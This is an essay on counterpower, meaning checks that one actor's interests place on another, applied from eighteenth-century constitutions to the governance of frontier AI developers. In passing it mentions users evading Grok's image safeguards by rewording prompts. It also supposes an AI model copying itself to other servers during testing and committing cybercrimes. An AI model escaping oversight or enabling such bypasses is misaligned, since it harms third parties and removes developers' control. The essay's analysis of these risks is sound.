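# Counterpower: using one actor's interests to restrain another, from constitutions to AI developers

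## What counterpower is and what it needs in order to work

Counterpower is an arrangement in which one actor, pursuing its own interests, restrains another. The oldest examples come from constitutions, where a parliament guarding its privileges restrains a king and the king restrains the parliament. Customers, insurers, employees and litigants can restrain a company in a similar way, since any of them may have selfish reasons to stop it from doing harm. Counterpower depends on each party's interests and its power to act on them, and does not require anyone to be good.

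A dispute from January 2026 has all the parts of counterpower. People were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, minors, and were sharing them on Musk's social network X. Apple, which distributes both apps through its App Store, decided that they broke its guidelines and demanded a plan for moderating content. xAI submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the "changes didn't go far enough". After another round of review, Apple approved X but not Grok, and warned that it could remove Grok from the store. It approved a later version of Grok. Apple did all this privately. The dispute became public after NBC News obtained a letter from Apple to three US senators, which *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* (The Next Web) describes in detail.

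Most of the women in the pictures had no part in any dealings between Apple and xAI, but the senators had given Apple a reason of its own to act. They asked Apple and Google to take the apps down until Musk dealt with the problem, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office in *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*. In their letter, which MacRumors quotes in *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026), they added that inaction would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that their stores are safer than direct downloads. Apple and Google rely on those claims when they oppose bills to open app stores to competition and when they defend themselves against charges of abusing their market power. Nobody outside Apple can tell how much this mattered to the company, which was also under heavy public pressure, as 9to5Mac notes in *Apple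 reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*.

In this case, Apple was the *counterweight*, the party that does the restraining, and xAI was the *target*, the party to be restrained. The counterweight's *stake* is what it gains by acting, or loses by not acting, when the target misbehaves. Apple's stake was its legal position and its reputation for safety. A *lever* is anything the counterweight can do or withhold that harms the target's interests. Apple's lever was access to people with iPhones. Other counterweights may use consent, money, insurance cover, labour or a lawsuit.

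The restraint was partial. NBC News found that users could still get around some of the new restrictions by rewording their prompts. Grok was still in both stores in December 2026, when Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, complained that the two companies still earn revenue from such apps. Sherman campaigns on the issue for the advocacy group UltraViolet and is not a neutral source, but the point about revenue is fair, because a store that takes a share of a developer's sales has reasons both to restrain the developer and to leave it alone.

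The word "counterpower" also has a narrower meaning in writing on AI. *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy* (Prewitt, 2025) uses it for organised bargaining with the technology's owners by workers or by people who hold valuable data. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith's "countervailing power" is a similar idea, limited to markets. The wider sense of counterpower, which includes insurers and courts as well as unions, goes back to the eighteenth century.

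### Montesquieu, Hume and Madison

The French jurist Montesquieu wrote that "every man invested with power is apt to abuse it" in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, the eleventh book of *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), and he concluded that "power should be a check to power". Dividing the work of government among separate bodies is not enough, because those bodies also need different interests. Venice gave lawmaking, administration and judging to three separate bodies, but all three drew their members from the same nobility, and Montesquieu thought they amounted to almost a single power.

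He also distinguished the power of resolving, which is the right to make a law or amend someone else's, from the power of rejecting, which is the right to annul what someone else has decided. He would give the nobles only the power of rejecting in matters of taxation, where others had most to gain by corrupting them. A corrupt noble could then block a tax but could not write one for his own benefit.

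In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), David Hume repeated the maxim that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man "a knave" who pursues only his private interest. Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the line from him. Hume admitted it is odd that the maxim is "true in politics" but "false in fact", since most people are not knaves. He gave two reasons to follow it anyway. Honour restrains individuals, but it weakens in a group, because a man who serves his party can count on its approval and soon learns to ignore everyone else. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if self-interest sways only the majority, the whole body acts as though it had no honest members.

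Hume then raised a case that seems to refute him. The House of Commons alone could grant money, and the crown could not govern without money, so the Commons could have stripped the king of his powers one grant at a time. Hume explained that it had not done so because most members would have lost by it: the crown had offices and honours to give away, and members wanted them. His opponents called this corruption. Hume accepted the word, though he rejected private bribery, and argued that some such influence was holding the constitution together. His argument makes it hard to defend a simple rule against paying the people who do the checking, because patronage can either undermine a check or act as one, depending on which body is more dangerous.

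James Madison applied these ideas to the design of government in *The Federalist 51* (1788). (Hamilton also claimed the essay, but internal evidence points to Madison.) Madison wrote that each branch should have "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. He called this a policy of supplying, "by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives". He thought that if the president or the judges depended on the legislature for their pay, and it could change that pay at will, their independence in everything else would exist in name only.

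Madison believed one could find the policy of using one actor's interests to restrain another "through the whole system of human affairs, private as well as public". That supports applying it to companies, but with some care, because a market has no constitution to assign offices, salaries and vetoes. Nobody appointed Apple to watch over xAI, for example. Actors in a market restrain each other with whatever interests and powers they happen to have, and a legislature that wants better restraints has to change what people gain, lose or may sue for.

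### What it is not

In command regulation, an authority forbids an act and punishes whoever commits it. The officials usually earn the same salary whether or not they catch anyone, so enforcement depends heavily on their diligence. The distinction between command regulation and counterpower is not sharp, because some officials also have a personal stake. An elected attorney general who wins votes by suing an unpopular company, for example, is both an official and a counterweight.

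Ordinary competition is less like counterpower than it looks. A rival with a better chatbot takes customers from xAI, but it gains nothing in particular when xAI stops misbehaving, and it may take the same shortcuts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews economic models in which competition makes matters worse. When firms must pay for safety research before they sell anything, more competitors leave each firm with fewer sales over which to spread the cost, so each spends less on it. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so has an interest in the article's recommendation of insurance, but the review of the models draws on other people's research.) A rival becomes a counterweight when it profits from opposing the misconduct itself, for instance by suing over a false safety claim.

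Transparency helps people see what a company does, but it doesn't give them a reason to act or the means to do so. In January 2026, anyone could read about Grok's images, but only Apple and Google could remove the app from the main phone app stores.

Appeals to conscience rely on the target to restrain itself. Hume's remark about honour is a reason for caution here, and it applies even if no one is wicked. A company whose employees believe in its mission is much like the party Hume described, because each employee can be sure that colleagues will approve of whatever seems to serve the common cause.

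### Five conditions

Putting the eighteenth-century texts next to the Grok affair gives five things that counterpower needs.

1. **The counterweight has a stake opposed to the misconduct.** General ill will towards the target does not count. The counterweight must lose something because of the misconduct, or gain something by stopping it.
2. **It can see the misconduct.** Grok's images were circulating on a public network, which made this easy. A company's decision to skip a safety test leaves no such trail. Montesquieu wanted the legislature to have the means of examining how the executive carried out its laws, for much the same reason.
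3. **It has a lever,** and a big enough one. Madison wanted the means of defence to be "commensurate to the danger of attack". A supplier that accounts for a thousandth of the target's costs can withdraw in protest without anyone noticing.
4. **The target cannot cheaply buy it off.** Buying off means paying or favouring a counterweight so that it does not use its lever; economists call this collusion. It need not involve an envelope of cash. A valuable contract that both sides would like to renew can do the same work. Capture is the slower process by which a checker comes to serve the party it checks.
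5. **Something restrains the counterweight in turn.** Madison doubted that a president should have an absolute veto: on ordinary occasions he might lack the firmness to use it, and on extraordinary ones he might abuse it "perfidiously". Apple's power to expel an app works equally well against a harmless competitor, and this is what the complaints about its market power are about.

A counterweight won't restrain its target unless it has a stake in doing so, can see the misconduct, and has some means of putting pressure on the target. If it meets those three conditions but can be bought, it may work for years until the target makes an offer. If it answers to nobody, it may become a bigger problem than the target was.

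### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows how the conditions fit together. The numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars.

Suppose the target is considering a shortcut, such as releasing a product without a test it had promised to run. The shortcut gains it *G*. If someone exposes the shortcut, the target loses *L*, and the probability of exposure is *q*. The target keeps *G* either way, so on average the shortcut brings it *G* − *qL*. The shortcut does not pay, and the target is deterred, if

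*qL* > *G*.

With *G* = 10, *L* = 50 and *q* = 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 × 50 = 15. That exceeds the gain of 10, so the target runs the test. The break-even probability is *G*/*L* = 0.2. (If exposure also wipes out the gain, the break-even point drops to 10/60, or about 0.17.)

The counterweight has its own sum to do. It gets a benefit *b* from exposing the target and pays a cost *c* for looking, complaining or suing. It acts if

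*b* > *c*.

With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1 it comes out 3 ahead, and acts.

The two conditions depend on each other, because *q* is 0.3 only while the counterweight gains by looking. Suppose the target starts locking up its records and the cost of looking rises from 1 to 5. The counterweight would now lose by looking, so it stops. If the chance of exposure by anyone else is 0.1, the target's expected loss falls to 5 and the shortcut is worth taking again, although the penalty has not changed. If a legislature doubled *L* to 100, the target would only become indifferent. Lowering the cost of looking enough for the counterweight to resume would deter the target more, because it would return *q* to 0.3 and the expected loss to 15.

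*L* is also limited, because a company cannot lose more than it has. A company that could not pay for the full harm it might cause is *judgment-proof*. If the target in the example has only 30 to lose, its expected loss is 9, and the shortcut is profitable.

The model assumes that the target knows the odds and cares only about averages, and it leaves out bribes. Its most useful feature is probably that neither condition includes the harm done to other people. Raising that harm from 1 to 1,000 changes nothing unless some of it counts toward the target's loss or the counterweight's benefit.

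### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

A firm that harms its customers tends to hurt its own business. Those it has cheated or injured stop buying from it, others hear about it, and investors and suppliers ask for better terms. *Third-party harm*, meaning harm to people who are neither customers nor business partners of the firm that causes it, does not set off this reaction, because the victims have no purchases to withdraw and the customers are served as well as before.

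The cleanest measurement comes from British finance. News of corporate misconduct usually leaks out over years, which makes its effect on a share price hard to isolate, but in the 2000s British regulators normally announced a case only once, at the end, together with the fine. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, collected 341 such announcements from 2001 to early 2011. They kept those about listed companies and excluded cases where news had leaked early, the compensation was unknown or something else had happened to the company, which left forty. For each, they compared the share's three-day return with the return predicted from the whole market's movement.

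In the 26 cases where the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products, its shares fell by 2.62% on average. In the 14 cases where the victims were third parties, they rose by 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the whole sample, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine.

To apply that ratio to the model, suppose the loss of 50 consists of a fine of 5 and 45 in lost business. If the victims are customers, the expected loss is still 15, which exceeds the gain of 10, so the target behaves. If the victims are third parties, the target loses no business, the expected loss falls to 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and the gain of 10 is worth the risk. A fine alone would have to exceed 33 to deter the target. The three researchers also concluded, in a column for VoxEU, that penalties should be much greater where the victims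 are third parties.

Fourteen cases is a small sample. The third-party offences were failures such as weak controls on money laundering and unreported transactions, much less serious than an oil rig fire, and Armour and colleagues suggest that some investors may have been relieved to hear of nothing worse. Still, the earlier American studies they cite found the same pattern, and there is a good reason to expect it.

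Markets do not protect customers perfectly. In the models that Trout reviews, firms take too little care when buyers cannot judge how safe a product is, and reputation restrains firms less as the number of competitors grows. Trout concludes that market pressure partly substitutes for liability law when the victims are customers ("product accidents"), but does so much less when they are not ("non-product accidents").

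The Grok affair suggests one way around this difficulty. The women in the images were third parties, and the market would ordinarily have responded only slightly to their injury. The senators tied that injury to something Apple wanted to keep, which gave a powerful company a stake in how the women were treated.

### The developers and the harms at issue

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. In the United States the group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX; in China it includes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Some of the harms they might cause fall on customers. Trout's examples are a user who follows a model's bad advice and a firm whose AI coding agent introduces a bug into a core technology platform, bringing down the systems that depend on it. Other harms fall on outsiders,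 such as an author whose copyrighted text a model reproduces, or the victims of a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. This last case is the hardest for market pressure to prevent, because a model still in testing has no customers who could leave. Trout covers only accidents, so deliberate misuse of the Grok kind is a further risk. Prewitt describes a political danger as well, that the owners of extremely capable AI could grow rich enough to control politics, and with it some of the bodies that might have restrained them.

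## Vetoes and divided authority

A veto is the simplest way to restrain another actor, who needs the veto holder's consent and can be refused it. The Roman republic gave one to its common citizens, the plebeians. According to tradition, they left the city in 494 BC to protest debt and harsh treatment by patrician magistrates, and returned only once they could elect their own officers, the tribunes. A tribune could forbid almost any act of a magistrate inside the city, and in time he could also block laws and decrees of the senate. He commanded no soldiers, but the plebeians had sworn an oath that made anyone who harmed him an outlaw whom any citizen could kill.

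The tribunes had a stake in resisting the nobles because the plebeians elected them every year. But Rome eventually had ten tribunes, and each could veto the others, so the nobles could stop a tribune by winning over just one of his colleagues. The historian Livy describes a patrician, Appius Claudius, recommending this tactic. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to share out public land that rich men were occupying, and another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill. Gracchus persuaded the assembly to vote Octavius out of office, which was unprecedented, and the bill passed. Senators and their followers beat Gracchus to death later that year.

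Each additional veto gives supporters of the status quo one more person they can persuade to block a change. This is useful for preventing dangerous actions, such as a company releasing an unsafe product, but harmful when the danger comes from failing to act.

### Parliament and the purse

The Stuart kings of seventeenth-century England raised money without Parliament when they could, partly by forcing their subjects to lend, and in 1672 Charles II stopped paying many of his creditors. After the revolution of 1688, the new king, William III, had to accept that he could not tax without Parliament's consent. Parliament granted much of his revenue for short periods, so he had to keep summoning it. Parliament in turn depended on him to choose the ministers and direct the war against France, which it could not do itself.

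North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that this made the crown's promises believable. Many of the people who lent to the government sat in Parliament or had friends there, so a default now needed the consent of those who would lose by it. Lenders offered far more money, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s.

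Later work has weakened the causal claim. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688 and moved mainly with wars. Clark (1996), in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth*, looked at private returns on land and similar assets, which should have fallen if property had suddenly become safer, and found no break at the revolution. The jump in borrowing is well established, but interest rates fell too late for the new constitution alone to explain the decline. Stasavage (2007), in *Partisan Politics and Public Debt*, offers a reason for the delay. The government's creditors were strongest in the Whig party, and its credit was better when the Whigs were in power. On this account, Parliament's veto protected lenders when the Whigs controlled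 it.

### Why both bodies must agree

*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) argues that dividing power helps the public only if the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests and policy needs the agreement of both. Otherwise, the two branches can collude to benefit themselves, or each can do so without the other's consent. An earlier version, *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), warns that a badly designed separation can hurt voters by creating a "common pool" problem, in which several officials draw on the same money and none gains by leaving it alone.

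A small example with invented numbers shows how that happens. A single ruler controls a treasury that takes in 100 a year, and voters can dismiss him only at the end of the year. He can take the full 100 and lose his job, or take a smaller sum each year and stay. If he values each year's money at 80% of the previous year's, then 20 a year forever is worth 20/(1 − 0.8) = 100 to him. Voters therefore have to let him take 20 a year, because if they allowed him less, he would do better to take everything.

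Now give two officials separate keys to the same treasury. Each can take whatever the other leaves, so each needs a yearly sum *r* large enough that

*r*/(1 − 0.8) = 100 − *r*,

which makes *r* about 16.7. Together they cost the voters 33 a year instead of 20. Dividing power has made matters worse, because there are now two people who could empty the treasury and voters have to keep both of them content.

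If every withdrawal needs both signatures, the figure falls back to 20. It falls no further while the officials cooperate, since they could still agree to take the 100 and split it. To push it below 20, the rules have to set the officials against each other, for example by letting one body decide how much to tax and the other how to spend it. Whoever raises the money then cannot count on pocketing it. Persson and his co-authors also point out that a separation of powers can reveal some of what officials know and voters do not.

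*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) uses a simpler game in which the private gains fall to zero. A president decides how much to tax, how much of the revenue to pay out to citizens, and how much to set aside for himself and a legislator. The legislator cannot change the taxes or the payments, only how he and the president divide the money set aside.

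Suppose taxes raise 40. Without a legislator, the president might keep 10 and pay out 30, since he likes money but also cares somewhat about the voters he comes from. If there is a legislator and the president sets aside 10, the legislator takes it, so the president gets nothing and his voters get 30. If the president sets aside nothing, he still gets nothing, but his voters get 40. He prefers that, so he sets aside nothing, and the voters receive the whole 40 even though both men would have liked to steal.

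The result depends on the legislator's power being narrow. If he could also cut the payments to citizens, he would take 10 for himself, as the president did. Montesquieu had a similar reason for letting his nobles reject a tax but not write one. Acemoglu and his co-authors call their result of zero an extreme case, and note that real presidents and legislatures bargain over both taxes and spending.

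### When one party holds both bodies

Levinson and Pildes (2006), in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, argue that party loyalty decides who opposes whom in government, because politicians' careers depend on their party. Madison had expected members of Congress to defend Congress, and presidents the presidency. On Levinson and Pildes's account, the two branches fight when different parties hold them, but when one party holds both, Congress has little reason to investigate or obstruct a president whose success helps its members win re-election. They cite research showing that Congress gives the executive less discretion when the other party holds the presidency.

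This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the separation of powers works automatically, and Stasavage's Whigs are an example of it. But requiring both bodies to consent still matters whenever they have different electorates or terms of office, because one party then finds it harder to win both. A constitution can also give powers directly to the opposition. In Germany, a quarter of the members of parliament can force it to open an inquiry, whatever the majority wants. A separate office with its own charter does little if the same people fill it, so a company should look at whom the veto holder depends on for its position and prospects.

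### When honest officials are cheap

In a model by Acemoglu and his co-authors, a check makes an official easier to bribe because it takes away his private gains.

The president who keeps 10 values another unit of money for himself no more than another unit for his voters. If a rich lobby asks him to take 1 from his voters, he will want at least 1 in return, so the lobby gains nothing. The lobby can gain much more by bribing the president who keeps nothing. If he would give up the entire 40 for a bribe of 5, the rich would pay 5 and collect 40.

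Voters in the model can see this coming. Without the check, they get 30 for certain. With it, they get 40 if the rich fail to organise a bribe and nothing if they succeed. If the chance of a bribe is above 25%, the voters do better on average by abolishing the check and letting the president help himself. (If presidents care more about their voters, a bribe takes away only part of the 40, and voters will tolerate a higher chance of it.)

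Acemoglu and colleagues think that something like this happened in three Latin American countries, where voters approved new constitutions that strengthened presidents:

- **Venezuela.** Carlos Andrés Pérez won the presidency on one platform and then introduced free-market reforms at odds with it. Hugo Chávez, first elected in 1998, promised to break a democracy that served only "oligarchical" interests. In 1999, 72% of those voting approved a constitution that replaced two legislative chambers with one and moved powers to the president. The legislature later let Chávez rule by decree for long periods, and in 2004 it enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 to 32 judges.
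- **Ecuador.** Several presidents ran on redistribution and dropped it once in office, and uprisings or a coup removed them. Rafael Correa told supporters, "We won the elections, but not power", and in one speech he spoke of opponents looking for "the man with the bag", meaning a bag of money for bribing politicians. In 2008, 64% approved a constitution that let him dissolve the legislature.
- **Bolivia.** Evo Morales lacked the two-thirds majority that he needed to write the constitution alone, and so failed to get unlimited re-election. In 2009, 61% approved a version that still strengthened the presidency. The share of Bolivians satisfied with their democracy rose from 24% in 2005 to 50% in 2009.

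The cases are consistent with the model but don't prove it. Much of the evidence consists of speeches by presidents who wanted more power, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that none of these presidents argued that checks make a president cheaper to bribe. Other scholars explain Chávez's rise by economic decline, high oil prices or disgust with corrupt parties. The model also doesn't show that the voters chose well in the long run, because it has a single round and so leaves out the possibility that a president without checks will make himself very hard to remove.

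The model also contains a better remedy than abolishing the check. Suppose an honest court uncovers half of all attempts at bribery. The chance of a bribe then falls from 40% to 20%, which is below the 25% threshold, so the voters keep the check. If the court is also open to bribes, the lobby has to pay both the judge and the president. By the model's logic, an open and generous salary should help too, because someone who is already comfortable will want a larger bribe before betraying the people he works for. A veto holder should gain nothing from the misconduct, but should be rewarded well enough to refuse a modest bribe.

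### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2023 the charity's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The directors chose their own successors, the independent ones held no shares, and investors such as Microsoft had no vote. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Four days after his dismissal he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

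The board had a clear legal right to do what it did. But the value of the business lay largely in people who were free to leave, so the board had to either reverse its decision or keep control of a company with hardly anyone in it. Because the directors owned no shares, nobody could sway them through the share price, but they also had little to gain by holding out against employees and investors with fortunes at stake.

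An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, and Stokel-Walker notes that the details are still disputed three years on, so the episode should not be read as simply a fight over safety. The board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it could have pointed to a specific and dangerous act. The episode still shows that a legal veto is not enough, since most of the board's members lost their seats after using their power once.

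### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

The next veto over OpenAI belonged to officials whom its staff could not threaten. American charities answer to state attorneys general, and OpenAI has its headquarters in California and its legal home in Delaware, so it had two of them to satisfy. In late 2024 it announced a plan to end the charity's control of the business. It gave up that part in May 2025, after talks with both offices. In October 2025 Kathleen Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California let a revised plan go ahead on conditions. These were the main ones:

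- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and must leave shareholders' returns out of account.
- A safety and security committee of the Foundation can order precautions, up to halting the release of a model.
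- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Voters elect the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so each risked losing votes by appearing to give away a charity's assets. Their veto was effective, since OpenAI changed its plan to win their consent. They had the most leverage before they consented, because once the restructuring had gone through, they could enforce the conditions they had set but could no longer block the deal.

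The continuing veto belongs to the Foundation, whose interests are less clearly opposed to those of the business. It received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board. If its committee halted a profitable model, the Foundation could lose billions it means to give away. The arrangement therefore requires joint consent without much conflict of interest between the parties. Directors are instructed to consider only the mission, but this does not change what they or the Foundation would gain from a release. OpenAI was still a public benefit corporation in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). The committee's power will be easier to judge if it ever stops something the company badly wants to sell.

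### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and became a publicly traded company in November 2026, gives a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose directors. The Trust holds this power through a special class of share that carries no right to profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which the Trust would first elect one of five directors and later three. It now has the right to fill four of seven seats. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which it offered its shares to the public, the Trust can generally remove those directors as well as elect them.

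This makes the Trust's veto indirect. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) reports that the company must notify the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and takes the purpose to be letting the Trust act through its directors. One advantage over OpenAI's 2023 arrangement is that the trustees would remain to choose new directors if staff and investors forced the existing ones out.

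Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the arrangements are meant to insulate from any financial interest in the company. This removes one reason to side with the company but gives them no particular reason to oppose it. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so those who let the public down answer to other trustees and risk mainly their reputations. A Roman tribune who betrayed the plebeians, by contrast, might face their anger at the next election.

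A trustee can also go on to work for the company. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job influenced him as a trustee. But a body meant to restrain a company is weaker if its members can hope to work there, and a ban on such moves for a few years would have few drawbacks. In October the Trust appointed the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs to a different empty seat, alongside Neil Buddy Shah (the chair), Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke. Cuéllar's seat remained vacant.

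A vacancy on the company's board mattered more. In early October, by loops's count, the Trust had filled only three of its four seats, so it lacked the majority it was entitled to. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and a representative of investors. If the board had split evenly between the two groups, the chief executive would have had the casting vote, unless he had a conflict of interest.

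*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that shareholders can apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and quotes an account of the trust agreement under which large, long-standing groups of shareholders can enforce it. loops found nothing in the company's charter that would let shareholders override the Trust without its consent, and concluded that any such power must lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Shortly before the share offering, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. This secrecy is itself harmful, because employees deciding whether to back the Trust in a crisis would want to know that its orders would stand.

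In the share offering, Anthropic's seven founders received 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. They can therefore outvote investors who want the company to put profit first, but also investors who think the founders are being reckless, which makes the Trust a more important check. The Trust's control of the board also exempts Anthropic from a stock exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. A separate board committee on safety and risk consists of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the Trust elected, by loops's reckoning.

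Directors of an ordinary company who receive a very high offer for it may have to sell, even if they distrust the buyer. In July 2026 a Delaware court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty to get the highest price, as Morrison Foerster explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026). Anthropic's directors could therefore turn down money for the sake of its mission with less fear of a lawsuit. The same law protects directors who favour shareholders, provided that they are well informed, have no personal interest in the outcome and have weighed the competing claims rationally. It allows directors to put the mission first but does not require them to. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the "real test" will come if the public benefit becomes costly. For the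 Trust, that test would mean removing directors, or threatening to, over a decision that the founders, the staff and the investors all wanted.

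## Customers, suppliers, investors and rivals

Customers, suppliers and investors have power over a company because it needs their goods or money. Nobody had to design this power, whereas Anthropic's founders deliberately gave the Trust its power over the board.

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the restraint on large companies now came from the other side of the market, from large buyers and organised workers. He called this countervailing power. Economists had taught that competitors restrain a seller, because a firm that overcharges loses customers to them. Galbraith pointed out that a handful of companies now dominated many American industries, and he expected such companies to avoid undercutting one another. Snyder's *Countervailing Power* (2008) gives two of Galbraith's examples, a national grocery chain that gets discounts from food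 producers and large carmakers that get them from steel producers.

Galbraith also thought that power on one side of a market tends to produce power on the other. A steelworker had reason to join a union because he could not easily leave his employer, and the employer's high profits gave the union something to win. Galbraith wanted the government to help people who were too weak to organise. He admitted one large exception, when demand exceeds supply, because a seller with other buyers waiting has little to fear from a buyer who threatens to leave.

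George Stigler, another economist, replied in 1954 that Galbraith had not explained why a strong buyer would eliminate a monopolist's gains when it could take a share of them. Alexander (2020), in *Countervailing Power*, a paper for the American Antitrust Institute, makes much the same objection. The institute campaigns for competition, so it has little sympathy for large buyers. An invented example shows the difficulty. A mill with no competitors makes flour for 4 a sack and sells it for 10 to many small bakeries, which add 1 for baking and sell the bread for 11. The bakeries merge into a chain and bargain the flour down to 7, which lowers the chain's costs to 8. If the chain has no rivals, it can still charge 11 and keep the 3 it saves. If other chains can get flour at the same price, competition will push the price of bread towards 8.

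Alexander thinks the mill and the chain will soon notice that they both benefit from expensive bread. She cites research by Dranove, Rothman and Toniatti, who found that a merger of middlemen lowers consumer prices only under a rare combination of conditions: suppliers face little competition, middlemen face a lot, and the two that merge are not close rivals.

The buyer also needs other suppliers to choose from. In studies that Snyder reviews, large buyers of drugs and hospital services got discounts only where several suppliers competed for their business.

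### Insurers and hospitals

The best modern evidence comes from American health care, where a few insurers bargain over prices with a few hospital groups. Barrette, Gowrisankaran and Town (2020), in *Countervailing Market Power and Hospital Competition*, used insurance claims from across the country to estimate how much patients value access to each hospital, and so how much an insurer would lose by dropping it. They calculated that a typical hospital merger would raise prices by 4.3% in an area at the 25th percentile of insurer concentration, but by only 0.97%, less than a quarter as much, at the 75th percentile, where insurers are stronger.

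Insurers pay these prices, and patients may see none of the saving. Ho and Lee (2013), in *Insurer Competition in Health Care Markets*, examined both sides of this problem using 2004 records from CalPERS, an agency that buys health cover for more than a million Californian public employees, retirees and their relatives. CalPERS offered plans from Blue Shield, Blue Cross and Kaiser. Ho and Lee modelled how families choose insurers and hospitals and how all the parties bargain, then simulated what would happen to Blue Shield if one of its two competitors disappeared.

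| Insurer removed | CalPERS bargains over premiums? | Change in Blue Shield's premiums | Change in the hospital prices it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Cross (16% of the market) | No | +11.0% | −1.1% |
| Blue Cross | Yes | −3.4% | −8.9% |
| Kaiser (about 40%) | No | +19.3% | +3.0% |
| Kaiser | Yes | +16.6% | +0.6% (indistinguishable from zero) |

The first row illustrates Stigler's objection, since Blue Shield pays the hospitals slightly less but charges families 11% more. Premiums fall only in the second row, where CalPERS bargains with Blue Shield on families' behalf and the insurer removed was a small one. Even there, families are worse off on balance because some have lost the plan they preferred. In the worst simulation, the loss is about $200 per person per year.

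The results depend on a model of bargaining and on one unusually large employer, so the exact figures may not carry over to other markets. But Alexander quotes the economist Leemore Dafny, who told the Senate that past insurer mergers had lowered payments to hospitals and doctors and raised premiums for patients.

All this bargaining is over the price and quality of what the parties trade. An insurer has no reason to ask whether a hospital's incinerator is poisoning the next town, unless the townspeople are its members or a court could make it pay. Armour and colleagues found the same gap in how share prices respond to fines. A powerful customer might therefore get a cheaper and more reliable AI model from a developer without making anyone else safer.

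### Chip and cloud suppliers

A developer cannot train or run a frontier model without enormous numbers of chips and the data centres that house them. Few companies can supply these, so those that can probably have more leverage over a developer than any other market partner. Amazon used this kind of leverage in January 2021, when its cloud business stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol, citing posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for about a month, but it was a small customer that Amazon could easily do without.

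Anthropic is a much harder customer to drop. By November 2026 it had committed to spend $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Many of the companies that receive this money also own part of Anthropic. Amazon had invested around $8 billion since 2023, and an April filing valued the resulting stake at roughly $74 billion (Fortune, 2026). That month Amazon agreed to invest another $5 billion, plus up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reaches certain milestones, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In November 2025, Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Google reportedly holds about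 14% of the company, according to the newsletter The State of AI.

Suppose Amazon objected to a new model and refused to run it. If the refusal cut Anthropic's value by 10%, Amazon would lose $7.4 billion on its stake, in addition to the sales that an ordinary supplier would lose.

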